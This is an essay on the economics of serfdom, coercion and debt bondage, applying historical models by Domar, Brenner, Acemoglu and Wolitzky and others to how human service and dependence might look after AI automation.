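A lord could have collected his due as rent in grain, as a share of the harvest or by hiring workers for a fixed wage. North and Thomas think he took labour because there was hardly any market for goods. Without market prices, a lord and a peasant who paid in produce would have had to haggle at length over how much grain, cheese and wool the peasant owed, and what would replace the barley if it failed. If the peasant gave days of work instead, each side could grow what it wanted on its own land. But a serf whom the lord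 could not dismiss had every reason to work slowly, so the lord had to pay for supervision. Once trade had grown enough for people to sell their crops easily, rents in money or produce became simpler to arrange, and labour dues lost their advantage.

Competition between lords limited what they could demand from serfs. A serf could run away to another manor, where the lord was also short of workers and unlikely to send him back. Lords sometimes agreed not to take each other's peasants, but any of them could gain by breaking the agreement. North and Thomas concluded that lords could exploit peasants for long only where a central authority enforced such agreements. They thought eastern Europe had such an authority and western Europe did not.

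The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea disputed most of this in *The Rise and Fall of A Theoretical Model* (1975), which argued against a "wholly voluntaristic and non-exploitative interpretation" of feudalism. He tested for exploitation by comparing a serf's life with the life he would have had as a free peasant if the villagers had held all the land, including the lord's. At Alwalton, dividing the abbot's 200 acres among the 23 villeins would have given each of them almost nine more acres, as well as the days of work they owed him. On this test, Hugh Miller gained from having a lord only if the abbot's protection was worth more to him than the extra land and the days combined.

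Fenoaltea pointed to documented cases of "seigneurial gangsterism" as late as the early fourteenth century, and suggested that mountain peasants may have stayed free because they had so little worth taking. He doubted that labour dues saved much haggling, since lords took rents in produce throughout the Middle Ages and people could have used grain or salt as money. He found it more plausible that lords valued labour dues for the authority they gave over workers, which lords could use to impose better farming methods or to reinforce social roles. Lords could still want to reinforce social roles even if they no longer needed the work.

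Some serfs seem to have thought they had a bargain with their lords. According to *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023), when Russia invaded Estonia in 1558, Estonian serfs rebelled on the grounds that their German-speaking lords had failed to protect them. The rebellion failed, and the Swedish crown, after taking over northern Estonia, confirmed the lords' privileges. Unlike Frankish vassals after 816, these serfs could not leave a lord who had failed to defend them, so any bargain bound only the serfs.

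Munro takes a middle position in his University of Toronto lectures. He thinks lords in the later medieval west rarely, if ever, captured the whole surplus from their peasants' land, and that peasants gave up freedom more willingly the more they valued security. Both accounts could therefore be right, but for different periods. Frightened villagers in the tenth century may have wanted a lord, and their descendants may no longer have wanted one once the country was safer.

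### Free land and bound peasants

Even if protection explains why people accepted a lord, it does not explain why lords forbade them to leave. The economist Evsey Domar offered a reason in *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969). He argued that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two of them can.

If land is free for the taking, a peasant can keep everything he produces on his own farm. He will not work for a landowner for less, and a landowner who pays him that much has nothing left. Domar's example is the American North before and after independence, which had free land and free farmers and therefore mostly family farms. A government that wants a class of landowners, perhaps to serve as its cavalry, can start by giving them all the land. But while workers are scarce, the landowners will bid against each other until wages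 take nearly the whole crop, so the government must also forbid the workers to move.

Suppose that a worker produces 100 bushels of grain a year and needs 50 to live. If the market wage is 100, a landowner who hires him makes nothing, but one who binds him and gives him only his keep makes 50. Now suppose the population grows until so many workers compete for each place that the market wage falls to 50. The landowner can hire a free worker for 50 and keep the other 50 as income from his land. Binding the worker would add nothing. In general:

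gain from binding a worker = market wage − cost of his keep

Domar accepts that free people probably work better. He argues that an owner will free his workers only if Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws, where Pf and Ps are what a free and a bound worker produce, Wf is the free worker's wage and Ws is the bound worker's keep. If a bound worker produces 90 bushels instead of 100 and his keep is 50, binding him is profitable only while the market wage is above 60. Lords should therefore lose interest slightly before wages fall to bare survival.

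Domar concludes that owning people becomes pointless in a crowded country, and they "become free provided they stay poor". The landowner lives on rent, since land rather than labour is now scarce. In a footnote, Domar allows that owners may still keep slaves, either for prestige, as a relic of more profitable times, or because a slave is more reliable than a hired man.

He also thought technology could either encourage or discourage bound labour. The cotton gin, a machine that cleaned raw cotton quickly, made slavery in the American South much more profitable, because planters could sell far more cotton and needed people to grow and pick it. Sheep might have had the opposite effect in medieval England, because a flock needs fewer workers than a field of wheat. Partial automation could make some workers more valuable and replace others, so an owner might have no use for field hands but still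 be keen to hold on to the one technician who could repair his machines.

Domar used "serfdom" and "slavery" interchangeably. His theory is about why owners stop people from leaving. It doesn't cover protection or explain the government's decision to impose serfdom. He admitted that free land doesn't guarantee serfdom, because serfdom also needs a government willing to impose it. Nor is free land necessary, because serfdom can outlast the labour scarcity that made it profitable.

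### When a worker costs more than he earns

In Domar's crowded country, the landowner still needs somebody to work his fields. Suppose instead that a machine can do a worker's job for the equivalent of 20 bushels a year. The worker can produce as much as before, but his work now saves the owner only the 20 bushels the machine would cost. Since his keep is still 50 bushels, an owner who bound him would lose 30 a year.

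This makes a bargain over work alone hard to strike. While the market wage is higher than the cost of keeping a worker, an owner gains by binding him, but the worker can live on the wage and does not need a lord. Once the wage is lower than that cost, the worker may badly need a lord, but his labour is worth less than his keep.

People and lords did strike such bargains in the past, and at least two things made them possible. First, the lord supplied something a wage could not buy, such as safety from raiders. Second, the worker could repay the lord later. The hungry man in the Tours document could not feed himself when he went to his lord, but his labour might have been worth more than his keep for decades afterwards. In effect, his lord lent him food against that future labour. Under full automation, a worker's labour would not later become worth more than his keep, so a lord who cared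 only about profit would have no reason to make the loan.

The cost of keeping a worker could fall too, since machines would also produce food and build houses. If it fell to 10 while the market wage fell to 20, binding a worker would again earn the owner 10. But this worker could live on half his wage, so he would be unlikely to accept a lord without some other reason, such as fear. The owner would have to force him, and whether that was profitable would depend on the cost of force.

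### What force is worth

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, put this decision into a mathematical model. An employer offers a worker a job, having first spent money on what they call "guns". The word covers anything that makes refusal more painful, including guards, a friendly court or a locked drawer full of workers' identity papers. If the worker refuses, he gets

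ū − g

where ū is his outside option and g is the harm the employer can do him before he gets away. He accepts the job if it is worth at least that much to him. An employer with more guns can therefore offer worse terms.

The next step is to work out how much force an employer would buy. The worker's task succeeds with probability a, which rises with his effort, and the employer pays him only when it succeeds. One more unit of force lets the employer cut that payment by one unit, so on average it saves him a. The total cost of force is ηχ(g). Here η measures how expensive force is in that society, which depends largely on its laws and technology, and χ(g) rises more and more steeply as g grows. The employer keeps adding force until the last unit costs as much as it saves:

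ηχ′(g) = a

An employer who wants more effort uses more force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that employers use more force when the product sells for a higher price or the worker is more productive, and less when force is expensive or the worker has good alternatives. The last result is surprising, because a worker with better alternatives might seem to require more force. In the model, a worker with poor alternatives is cheaper to employ, so the employer asks him for more effort, which makes force more valuable.

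Automation would give employers reasons to use both more force and less. Drones and cameras would make force cheaper, and job losses would leave people with worse alternatives, so employers would use more of it. But machines that made the same goods as workers would lower the price of those goods, so employers would want less effort from workers and have less use for force.

Owners might use more force in the early stages of automation, while they still need many workers, and much less at the end. In a simple case where χ(g) is g²/2, the rule becomes g = a/η. If a is 0.5 and η is 0.1, g is 5. If cameras halve the cost of force and machines reduce the effort worth asking for by a fifth, g rises to 8. If machines instead reduce that effort by nine-tenths, and force still costs half as much, g falls to 1.

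The model leaves out the cost of keeping a worker alive, so if force were almost free, employers in it would go on coercing people for tiny gains. Adding Domar's 50 bushels for a worker's keep restores a limit on coercion, since nobody would profit from forcing a person to do 20 bushels' worth of work and then feeding him properly. A brutal employer could avoid that cost for a while by letting workers starve, as some labour camps have done. That would be horrific, but it would not resemble lordship, because the workers would not get a living.

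Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider what happens to people who run away. Some find a free employer, who pays ũ. Others, with probability γ, run into another coercive one. If G is the average amount of force that coercive employers use, the outside option becomes

ū = ũ − γG/(1 − γ)

If half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, each unit of average force lowers every worker's outside option by one unit. If nine in ten do, the reduction is nine units. A single decent refuge would therefore matter a good deal, as would a public income that people could collect wherever they lived.

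Their analysis also gives a reason why employers might coerce workers even when labour is cheap. Employers may have to invest in force before they know how many workers they will find, and the investment is more profitable when labour is plentiful because they are more likely to find workers to use it on. Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson had earlier found that Europeans were more likely to set up forced labour and similar institutions in densely populated colonies. A network of drones and cameras would also cost much the same whether it watched a hundred people or ten thousand, but its owner would still need a profitable use for those people.

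### Russia and the Black Death

Domar took his idea from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden for 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595. It could not pay its large army from taxes, so it gave soldiers land and expected peasants to support them. But Moscow's conquest of the Volga valley, which began in 1552, opened up better soil in the east, and peasants left the old estates in large numbers. Magnates attracted other peasants with privileges and protection.

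In central Russia, the smaller landholders were losing the competition for the last free peasants, so they pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. The magnates, who were winning, preferred free movement. The government had its own reasons to side with the smaller landholders, since migration disrupted tax collection. Village communities also objected when neighbours left, because those who stayed had to pay the leavers' taxes. Domar built his theory on this case, so the case cannot also test the theory, but it does suggest that owners who are losing workers to rivals would want a ban on recruiting each other's people.

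The Black Death is a better test. It killed a large part of Europe's population within a few years and left the land as it was, so Domar's theory predicts more serfdom, but in western Europe serfdom declined. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" in explaining this. He suggested that English landowners could not act together because the plague had hit some estates much harder than others, and the landowners who lost the most workers wanted to recruit other lords' peasants. He also considered whether lords had switched to sheep and needed fewer workers, but found that English wool exports had fallen by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400.

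Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model can explain why labour scarcity led to more coercion in eastern Europe and less in the west. Having fewer workers raised the price of grain, which gave lords more reason to use force, but it also improved workers' opportunities elsewhere, which gave lords less reason to use it. Serfs in the west could run away to towns. The east had few towns, and western buyers wanted its grain, so the effect of grain prices was probably stronger there, while the effect of outside opportunities was probably stronger in the west.

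The Marxist historian Robert Brenner thought that explanations based on scarcity missed the main point. His *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976) noted that the same fall in population was followed by freedom in England but by serfdom in Brandenburg, East Prussia and Poland, where peasants had been among the freest in Europe. Lords also tightened their control in Catalonia, and English lords tried to do so after the plague. Their courts charged villeins more for permission to leave, demanded more people to vouch for them and limited how long they could stay away. Brenner called serfdom "a relationship of power" and argued that the success of such efforts depended on the conflicts that followed, with peasants ending serfdom where they were strong enough.

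These explanations are largely compatible. Scarcity of labour gives lords a motive to bind it, and Brenner explains why only some of them could. Domar himself left the political explanation to historians. The weakness of Brenner's account is that it is hard to measure a class's strength except by seeing which class won.

### English lords with workers to spare

Thirteenth-century England is a better guide than the Black Death to what lords do when labour is cheap. The country was crowded, and many people wanted land. As Domar's theory would predict, lords were fairly relaxed about villeins leaving. A villein could usually buy a licence to go, provided he came back once or twice a year to attend a local court.

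But lords kept their legal rights over villeins when labour was cheap. Brenner describes how they used those rights to demand more labour, higher entry fines and extra taxes, which they could not impose on free tenants. At Alwalton, too, the villeins' labour services seem to have grown between the 1120s and 1279. Brenner may exaggerate how freely lords could raise their demands, since Bailey later found that custom had largely fixed the amount of tallage by about 1300. Lords still had their legal rights when the plague made workers scarce again, and could use them to try to stop villeins from leaving.

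These lords profited mainly from the villeins' need for land. Battle Abbey had no legal power over the tenants on its manor of Marley, who were free, and it could not raise their rents. It tried for a long time to reduce them to villein status and failed. It then bought them out and, from the early fourteenth century, farmed the whole manor with hired workers. Brenner says that hardly any English landlords copied it, because most could squeeze their villeins instead.

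An owner of machines might behave like either kind of lord, depending on whether he already had police powers over a district. If he did, he might keep them in reserve even when he had no immediate use for the residents' work. Otherwise he would have little reason to acquire them, because he could hire the few people he needed at low wages.

A lord who owned enough of the land could also do well without binding anyone. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* (Conning, 2004) extends Domar's theory to cases where a few landowners have power over the prices of both land and labour. Depending on who owns the land, how much there is and how people farm it, the result can be slavery, serfdom, or free labour, sometimes with an obligation to work for the landlord as part of a tenancy.

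### Villages in Bohemia

Countries differ in politics as well as in labour supply, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of labour scarcity. Klein and Ogilvie (2018), in *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, instead compared 11,670 serf villages within one country, Bohemia (now part of the Czech Republic), using records from 1757. For each village, they calculated how much land there was per household and how much forced labour the serfs owed.

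Serfs owed more labour where land per household was more plentiful. In about three-quarters of the villages, 10 per cent more land per household went with 2 to 3.4 per cent more human labour. The effect on labour with draught animals was about three times as large. Klein and Ogilvie suggest this was because animals were harder to hide from the lord and serfs had fewer other ways to earn money with them.

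*Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards 2021), a longer version of the study, explains why labour did not move to the villages that needed it. A serf needed his lord's consent to leave, even for another village on the same estate. The state required lords to punish runaway serfs from other estates and send them back, and its laws let lords jointly commit not to compete for serfs. North and Thomas thought any such agreement would be undermined without a central authority, and the state's role addressed that problem. Village charters also fixed the number and size of the farms, and both lords and villagers resisted changes.

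Those rules make the comparison cleaner, but a Bohemian household's legal class both reflected the size of its farm and determined how much labour it owed. Part of the link between land and labour may therefore be a kind of rent, with bigger farms owing more work, which would have existed even if lords had never thought about scarcity.

The study found little sign that nearby towns helped serfs. Only 3 to 4 per cent of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, against 17 to 19 per cent of western Europeans, and townspeople used their privileges to keep out rural competitors. Labour scarcity did help serfs in extreme cases. After the Thirty Years War (1618–48), lords temporarily excused some nearly empty villages from forced labour, apparently because the survivors needed all their time to stay alive. Workers' need to survive therefore also limited coercion, since lords could take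 only what was left after that need was met.

### Estonian labour contracts

Raster's study of Estonia comes closest to an experiment. From the sixteenth century, officials there recorded the labour, goods and money that each serf household owed, in books that were binding on both lord and serf. Raster transcribed thousands of these entries and compared manors that had lost many people to plague with manors that had lost few. Plague struck three times in the period he studied, in the early 1600s, 1657 and 1710–12. The last outbreak cut the population from about 400,000 to 170,000.

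The comparison works only if the plague did not hit manors harder where lords were already harsher. The variation in deaths between neighbouring manors baffled witnesses at the time. Raster checked many other characteristics, including soil, roads and farm animals, and found that none predicted which manors within a county would suffer most.

After each plague, lords demanded more labour where more people had died. After the last one, a typical difference between manors in population loss (one standard deviation) was associated with about two more days of work per week for each Haken, a unit of roughly six hectares of good land. This was an increase of about 8 per cent on the average of 27.5 days. A second method, which uses recorded plague deaths to predict population loss, gives an increase of about 20 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to twice as large.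 After the two earlier plagues, the effect was only 2 or 3 per cent.

These are modest changes to a very heavy burden. On the 1732 average, a household with a quarter of a Haken owed almost seven days' work a week between its members, while Hugh Miller's owed three. Scarcity helps explain why some Estonian manors were harsher than others, but not why Estonian serfs were so much worse off than English ones. The Estonian lords controlled access to the towns, returned each other's runaways and were a separate, German-speaking elite. These conditions gave them the power over peasants that Brenner thought decisive.

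The end of Estonian serfdom largely seems to fit Domar's prediction. The landowners' assembly abolished it in 1816 in the northern province and in 1819 in the southern one, long after the population had recovered from the plague. The freed peasants got no land. Many lords evicted them or kept charging rent in days of work, which stayed legal until 1849 in the south and 1856 in the north, and living standards seem to have fallen. Revolts and Enlightenment ideas also contributed to the decision, so it is unclear how much cheap labour mattered. Peasants who moved after abolition chose manors that demanded, on average, 2.3 fewer days of work per Haken a week, so the right to leave was valuable even to very poor people.

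### Debt bondage today

Forced labour is not rare in poor and crowded countries today, although we would expect it to be if lords bound workers only when labour was scarce. Raster cites an International Labour Organization estimate that at least 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, 2.7 million more than in 2016. Acemoglu and Wolitzky break down an earlier estimate of 12.3 million. States forced about a fifth of these people to work, private employers forced two-thirds into work such as farming, mining and domestic service, and the remaining 14 per cent were forced into sex work.

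Debt bondage is one of the main forms of private forced labour. In the brick kilns of India and Pakistan, an owner may lend a poor family money for a wedding or a hospital bill, and the family moves to the kiln to work off the debt. The owner sets the rate for each thousand bricks, deducts repayments and keeps the accounts. A family that still owes money at the end of the season has to come back for the next one. India banned the practice in 1976 and Pakistan in 1992, but both laws have been hard to enforce. This arrangement is closer to feudal labour than most of what people now call feudal. The family gives labour, gets a bare living and is tied to a particular man, who may use force to keep them, but they rarely get protection in return.

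A kiln owner can gain from bonded labour even though wages are low, because his gain depends on how much less he pays than he would have to pay free workers. If the market wage is $4 a day and an indebted worker receives $3, a family of four workers saves him $800 over a 200-day season. That is a good return if the police ignore the practice and the only costs are a loan and a watchman. The kiln also needs its full crew throughout a short dry season, when workers can be scarce even if they are plentiful the rest of the year.

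Families take the work to get the loan. A bank would want collateral they do not have, but the kiln owner accepts their future labour instead, much as the Frankish lord did. Some people enter forced labour after an employer lies to them about the job, but others know what they are agreeing to. The economist Garance Genicot has argued that banning these agreements can still make workers who knowingly enter them better off as a group, because other lenders then have a reason to serve them.

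Debt bondage therefore weakens the version of Domar's conclusion in which cheap labour sets people free. Employers still gain from binding cheap workers if they need the work and can pay less than the market would. Debt bondage fits the stricter version, in which binding becomes unprofitable only when a person's work is worth less than the cost of keeping him. If a machine could mould bricks for less than the cost of feeding a family, the kiln owner would have no reason to hold the family or to lend them money for the hospital.

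Sex work and domestic service might be different, because some of the people who pay for them want a human being and would not necessarily pay less if a cheaper machine were available. An employer could still profit from forcing someone to do this work after machines had taken over the fields and kilns.

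## What human work and service would be worth after automation

Automation's effect on wages in general would partly determine how many people could live by serving others in an automated economy, and on what terms, because those wages are what a servant could earn elsewhere. In late 2026 the United States was still far from full automation, though office hiring had weakened.

### Office jobs and forecasts in 2026

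The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. This estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

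The size of the gap depends on which years set the trend. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extends 2015–19 growth and finds about 3 million jobs missing. AI is only one possible cause, since employers hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose. A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, finds that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment, but not the rapid drop in hiring at the firms most exposed to AI. Older workers in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs, according to a 2026 brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. So far, AI has probably closed some openings for beginners without much reducing overall demand for human work.

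Most forecasters expect broad automation to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that this had happened. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047.

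These dates may be too late. The experts also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and one model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. But the definition leaves out physical work, and an AI that cost five times as much as a person would replace few people. Full automation is a stricter condition and would presumably come later.

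### A wage that rises and then collapses

Wages could rise for much of the way to full automation and then fall steeply. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as many small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task up to a level of difficulty that rises as computing improves. Because production needs the whole range of tasks, people who do the remaining ones become more valuable as machines speed up the rest. If robots could cook a thousand meals an hour but only people could serve them, a restaurant would pay well for waiters.

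This lasts only while there are enough human-only tasks to occupy everyone. In the model, labour stays scarce as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is machine capacity, L is human capacity in the same units, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. If machine capacity is ten times human capacity, the condition holds until machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. Beyond that point some people have to take work that machines also do, and competition pulls the wage down to what a machine earns for the same work.

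The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to their example with this ratio, in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. It shows wages and output as multiples of their levels before any automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 11.0 |

In this example, the wage peaks when machines can do about 82 per cent of tasks and then falls by about 85 per cent, while output keeps rising. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that rising wages would be poor evidence against a coming collapse. The example treats all workers as identical. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most workers lose.

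A falling labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, is not a reliable warning of falling wages either. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy wages peak at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the labour share is above that level, more automation raises wages while lowering the share. In the table, this happens between 50 and 82 per cent automation, where the labour share falls from nearly all of output to about 84 per cent and the wage almost triples.

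Investment can postpone the collapse in wages. If owners increased machine capacity from ten to a hundred times human capacity, labour would stay scarce until machines could do 99 per cent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and investment, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always stay out of reach of machines, but if machines master every task, wages collapse however much people save. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation within five or twenty years, output grows about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, but workers end up with very little of it.

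Another of their scenarios fits the argument about lords better. In it, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, perhaps most office work, but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough new machinery to make workers scarce again. A worker who accepted a lord during the collapse could still be bound to him after the recovery, like the hungry man at Tours who signed for life. The lord would then also have Domar's reason for keeping the worker, whose market wage would again be higher than the cost of his keep. A temporary collapse may therefore be more likely to produce bound labour than a permanent one.

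### Working while computers are busy elsewhere

Even under full automation, people could keep paid work as long as computing power remained scarce. The argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or teach 10 lessons, and a person can draft one contract or teach one lesson. If machines are scarce and contracts are valuable, an hour of machine time might cost $500. A lesson from the machine then costs $50, and a person can win the job by charging $45. The machine teaches ten times as fast, but its owner earns more by using it to draft contracts and leaving the teaching to people.

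The person's wage, however, depends on the price of machine time:

highest wage = cost of an hour of machine time × (person's output ÷ machine's output)

If owners build more machines until an hour of machine time costs $20, the teacher can earn no more than $2 for a lesson. At one lesson an hour, 2,000 hours of work a year would bring in $4,000. The teacher could earn $20,000 a year only if machine time cost at least $100 an hour. So comparative advantage explains why there would be work for everyone at some wage, but it does not guarantee that the wage would cover food and rent.

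How long the teacher could earn a living therefore depends on how long computing power stays scarce. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first and later the same return as any other capital, though they say the adjustment could take a long time. Chip factories are slow to build, so people might do well in the meantime.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares the arrival of robots to immigration. If immigrants and natives have different skills, both groups gain by specialising. Some native workers may lose, but in the simplest models natives' total wages rise. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages end up unchanged once there is enough equipment for everyone. By this analogy, robots would not impoverish workers as a group.

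The comparison fails if investors stop making equipment for people. A building worker produces much more with a crane, but if the same money earned more as a robot, investors would build robots and the worker would have to manage with old cranes. Trammell and Korinek give a simple model in which wages then rise only if

growth in the productivity of human work > α/(1 − α) × growth in robot efficiency

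where α is the share of income that goes to equipment in the part of the economy that employs people. If α is one-third, human work has to improve at more than half the rate at which robots do. So if robots became 10 per cent more efficient every year, human productivity would have to grow by more than 5 per cent a year, against about 2 per cent in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. Shortages of land and other natural resources would make the outlook for wages worse.

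Trammell and Korinek also point out that people still spend money on horses and sailing boats, long after engines replaced them. Economic theory cannot determine whether human services would also hold their price. The example is only partly reassuring, since horses lost most of their work, and many of those that remain depend on people who enjoy having them. A retainer in an automated economy would similarly depend on an employer who enjoyed having one.

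### Paying for a human being

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, thinks human services would do much better after automation than horses did. He uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where a person's involvement is part of what the customer wants, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, restaurants and crafts. He counts nearly 50 million American jobs in it already.

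Imas's main evidence is how people's spending has changed as they grew richer. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Machines made food cheap, and people spent the savings on other things. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. The top fifth of American households now spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio is much higher for eating out, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer, using detailed household data, found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

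Imas expects this to continue because people value having what others cannot have. He and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that the experimenters would bar some randomly chosen participants from getting it. In a later experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 per cent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but only 21 per cent more for an AI-made print. Bidders seem to have assumed that anything made with AI could be copied.

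These experiments show that some buyers care who made an object, but not that a patient would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot were equally good. The spending figures have a similar weakness, because wealthy families who hire tutors have not yet been able to choose a machine that teaches as well. Imas's best example is therefore Starbucks, which could automate much of its coffee-making and tried to. The company decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas, because customers stayed longer when the service was more personal. But that is one company's experience, and its customers may have disliked the particular machines and routines rather than automation itself.

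Philip Trammell objected that people today are hundreds of times richer than in the early Middle Ages but spend almost nothing on human performers. At any given time the rich buy more human service than the poor do, but inventors keep creating new things that people would rather have. AI would speed up invention, so future consumers might always have something better to buy than another person's time. Imas replied that performers are too narrow a test, since care, education and hospitality are already large sectors. He claims only that labour would keep some share of income, not that its share would hold up. Trammell's point seems right about goods nobody has invented yet. Imas's is stronger for care, where many people may want a person rather than a better product, but neither argument is enough to estimate how large the human-service sector would be.

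A society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and show that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. The law already protects some workers in a similar way, because a licensed doctor or lawyer has to answer for mistakes even when a machine did part of the work.

In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) expect verified human work to command a high price but support few livelihoods, with most of the gains going to whoever owns the AI infrastructure. Buyers would pay more for such work because it was scarce, so the premium would shrink if millions of displaced workers offered it.

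The number of livelihoods also depends on who has money to spend. If a public income or widely held shares gave everyone something to spend, a music teacher could have forty pupils. If almost all income went to a few owners, she would have to find an owner who liked music. Imas earlier described a related danger, that the economy could shrink if displaced workers had no money and owners already had everything they wanted. He now thinks owners would keep spending because the desire for status is never satisfied.

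### Why Smith's lords fed a thousand people

A few very rich buyers with more income than they could use on themselves would resemble the great landowners Adam Smith described in Book III of the *Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith argues that these landowners kept crowds of retainers because their estates produced far more food than their families could eat and, without trade or fine manufactures, they had nothing to exchange the surplus for. The retainers had nothing to give in return except obedience. Smith's example is Cameron of Lochiel, a Highland chief whose rents never exceeded £500 a year, but who took 800 of his own people into the Jacobite rebellion of 1745.

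Trade and manufacturing changed this by offering landowners things they could enjoy alone. Smith imagines a lord spending on a pair of diamond buckles what would have kept a thousand men for a year. The lord's spending still supported many people, including the jeweller and the miners, but each of them had hundreds of other customers and owed him no obedience. Lords dismissed their retainers and, in Smith's view, lost their private power as a result. Smith probably makes the change sound too peaceful, since English kings were also passing laws against retaining, but his account of the economic motive does not depend on the change being peaceful.

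If machines made goods almost free, Smith's reasoning would support two opposite conclusions. Owners would have even less use for retainers than an eighteenth-century lord, because they could buy many more pleasures, including robots that waited on them better than any footman. But the buckles displaced the thousand men only because they cost as much as the men did. An owner who could have any jewel for a few cents would still have nearly all his income left, like a lord with barns full of grain. Human attention might then be one of the few things he could spend it on that machines could not supply.

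A feudal lord with surplus grain could do little with it except feed people, whereas an owner of machines could buy land or build more machines. Smith wrote in *Of the Accumulation of Capital, or of Productive and Unproductive Labour* that a servant's labour "adds to the value of nothing", while a manufacturing worker's labour covers his keep and earns his employer a profit. An owner who spent his income on servants would fall behind one who spent it on robots. Retinues therefore seem more likely among owners who feel secure than among those still competing for position.

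### How many people could owners keep?

If 10,000 owners each kept 1,000 people, they would employ 10 million, or about 6 per cent of the American workforce of roughly 170 million. The table varies the number of owners and the number of people each keeps.

| Owners | People each one keeps | Total | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 6% |
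| 10,000 | 17,000 | 170 million | 100% |
| 1 million | 10 | 10 million | 6% |
| 1 million | 100 | 100 million | 59% |

If retainers spent a third of their pay on other people's services, and those people did the same, 10 million retainers would also support another 5 million workers at the same pay. The total of 15 million would be about 9 per cent of the workforce, well below the number of Americans who already work in Imas's relational sector.

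These figures assume that all the owners live in the United States and keep only Americans. In the LessWrong post about the butcher, 10,000 owners hold all the world's machines. If each of them kept 1,000 people, those people would make up about 0.3 per cent of a world workforce of some 3.6 billion.

Money would not be the main limit. Even keeping the entire American workforce at $20,000 each would cost $3.4 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's present output, and an automated economy might produce many times more than today's. Split among the 10,000 owners, that would be $340 million a year each, a modest part of their incomes if they owned nearly everything.

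An owner's time is a tighter limit. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year. Divided equally among 1,000 retainers, that is less than six hours each, and among 17,000 it is about 20 minutes each. He could enjoy the personal service of perhaps a few dozen people. The rest would have to serve as an audience, a political following, guards or a display of wealth, and he would hardly know most of them. They would depend on him personally for their living, but would not have the personal bond with him that a vassal's oath created.

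On these figures, lords could probably employ a large part of the population only if there were many more of them or if they wanted enormous followings. With 10,000 owners with ordinary tastes, more than nine people in ten would not be retainers. They might live on a public income, trade with one another or go without. Retainers might even be privileged, as many were in fifteenth-century England.

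### When service becomes a tie

Imas's baristas and nurses differ from retainers because they sell their time, usually to many customers or to an employer who competes for staff, and can leave for another job. Even a live-in servant has this freedom if other households would hire her. The relationship becomes feudal in style when a single employer provides both her work and her home, and leaving him means losing her livelihood.

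Smith's craftsman and retainer differ in how many customers they depend on, so concentrated wealth could turn an ordinary service job into dependence without any change to the contract. A personal chef who cooks for fifty families loses about 2 per cent of her income if one of them dismisses her. If only one household in the district can pay for a chef, dismissal takes all her income, so its owner can demand nearly anything she would find less bad than losing the job.

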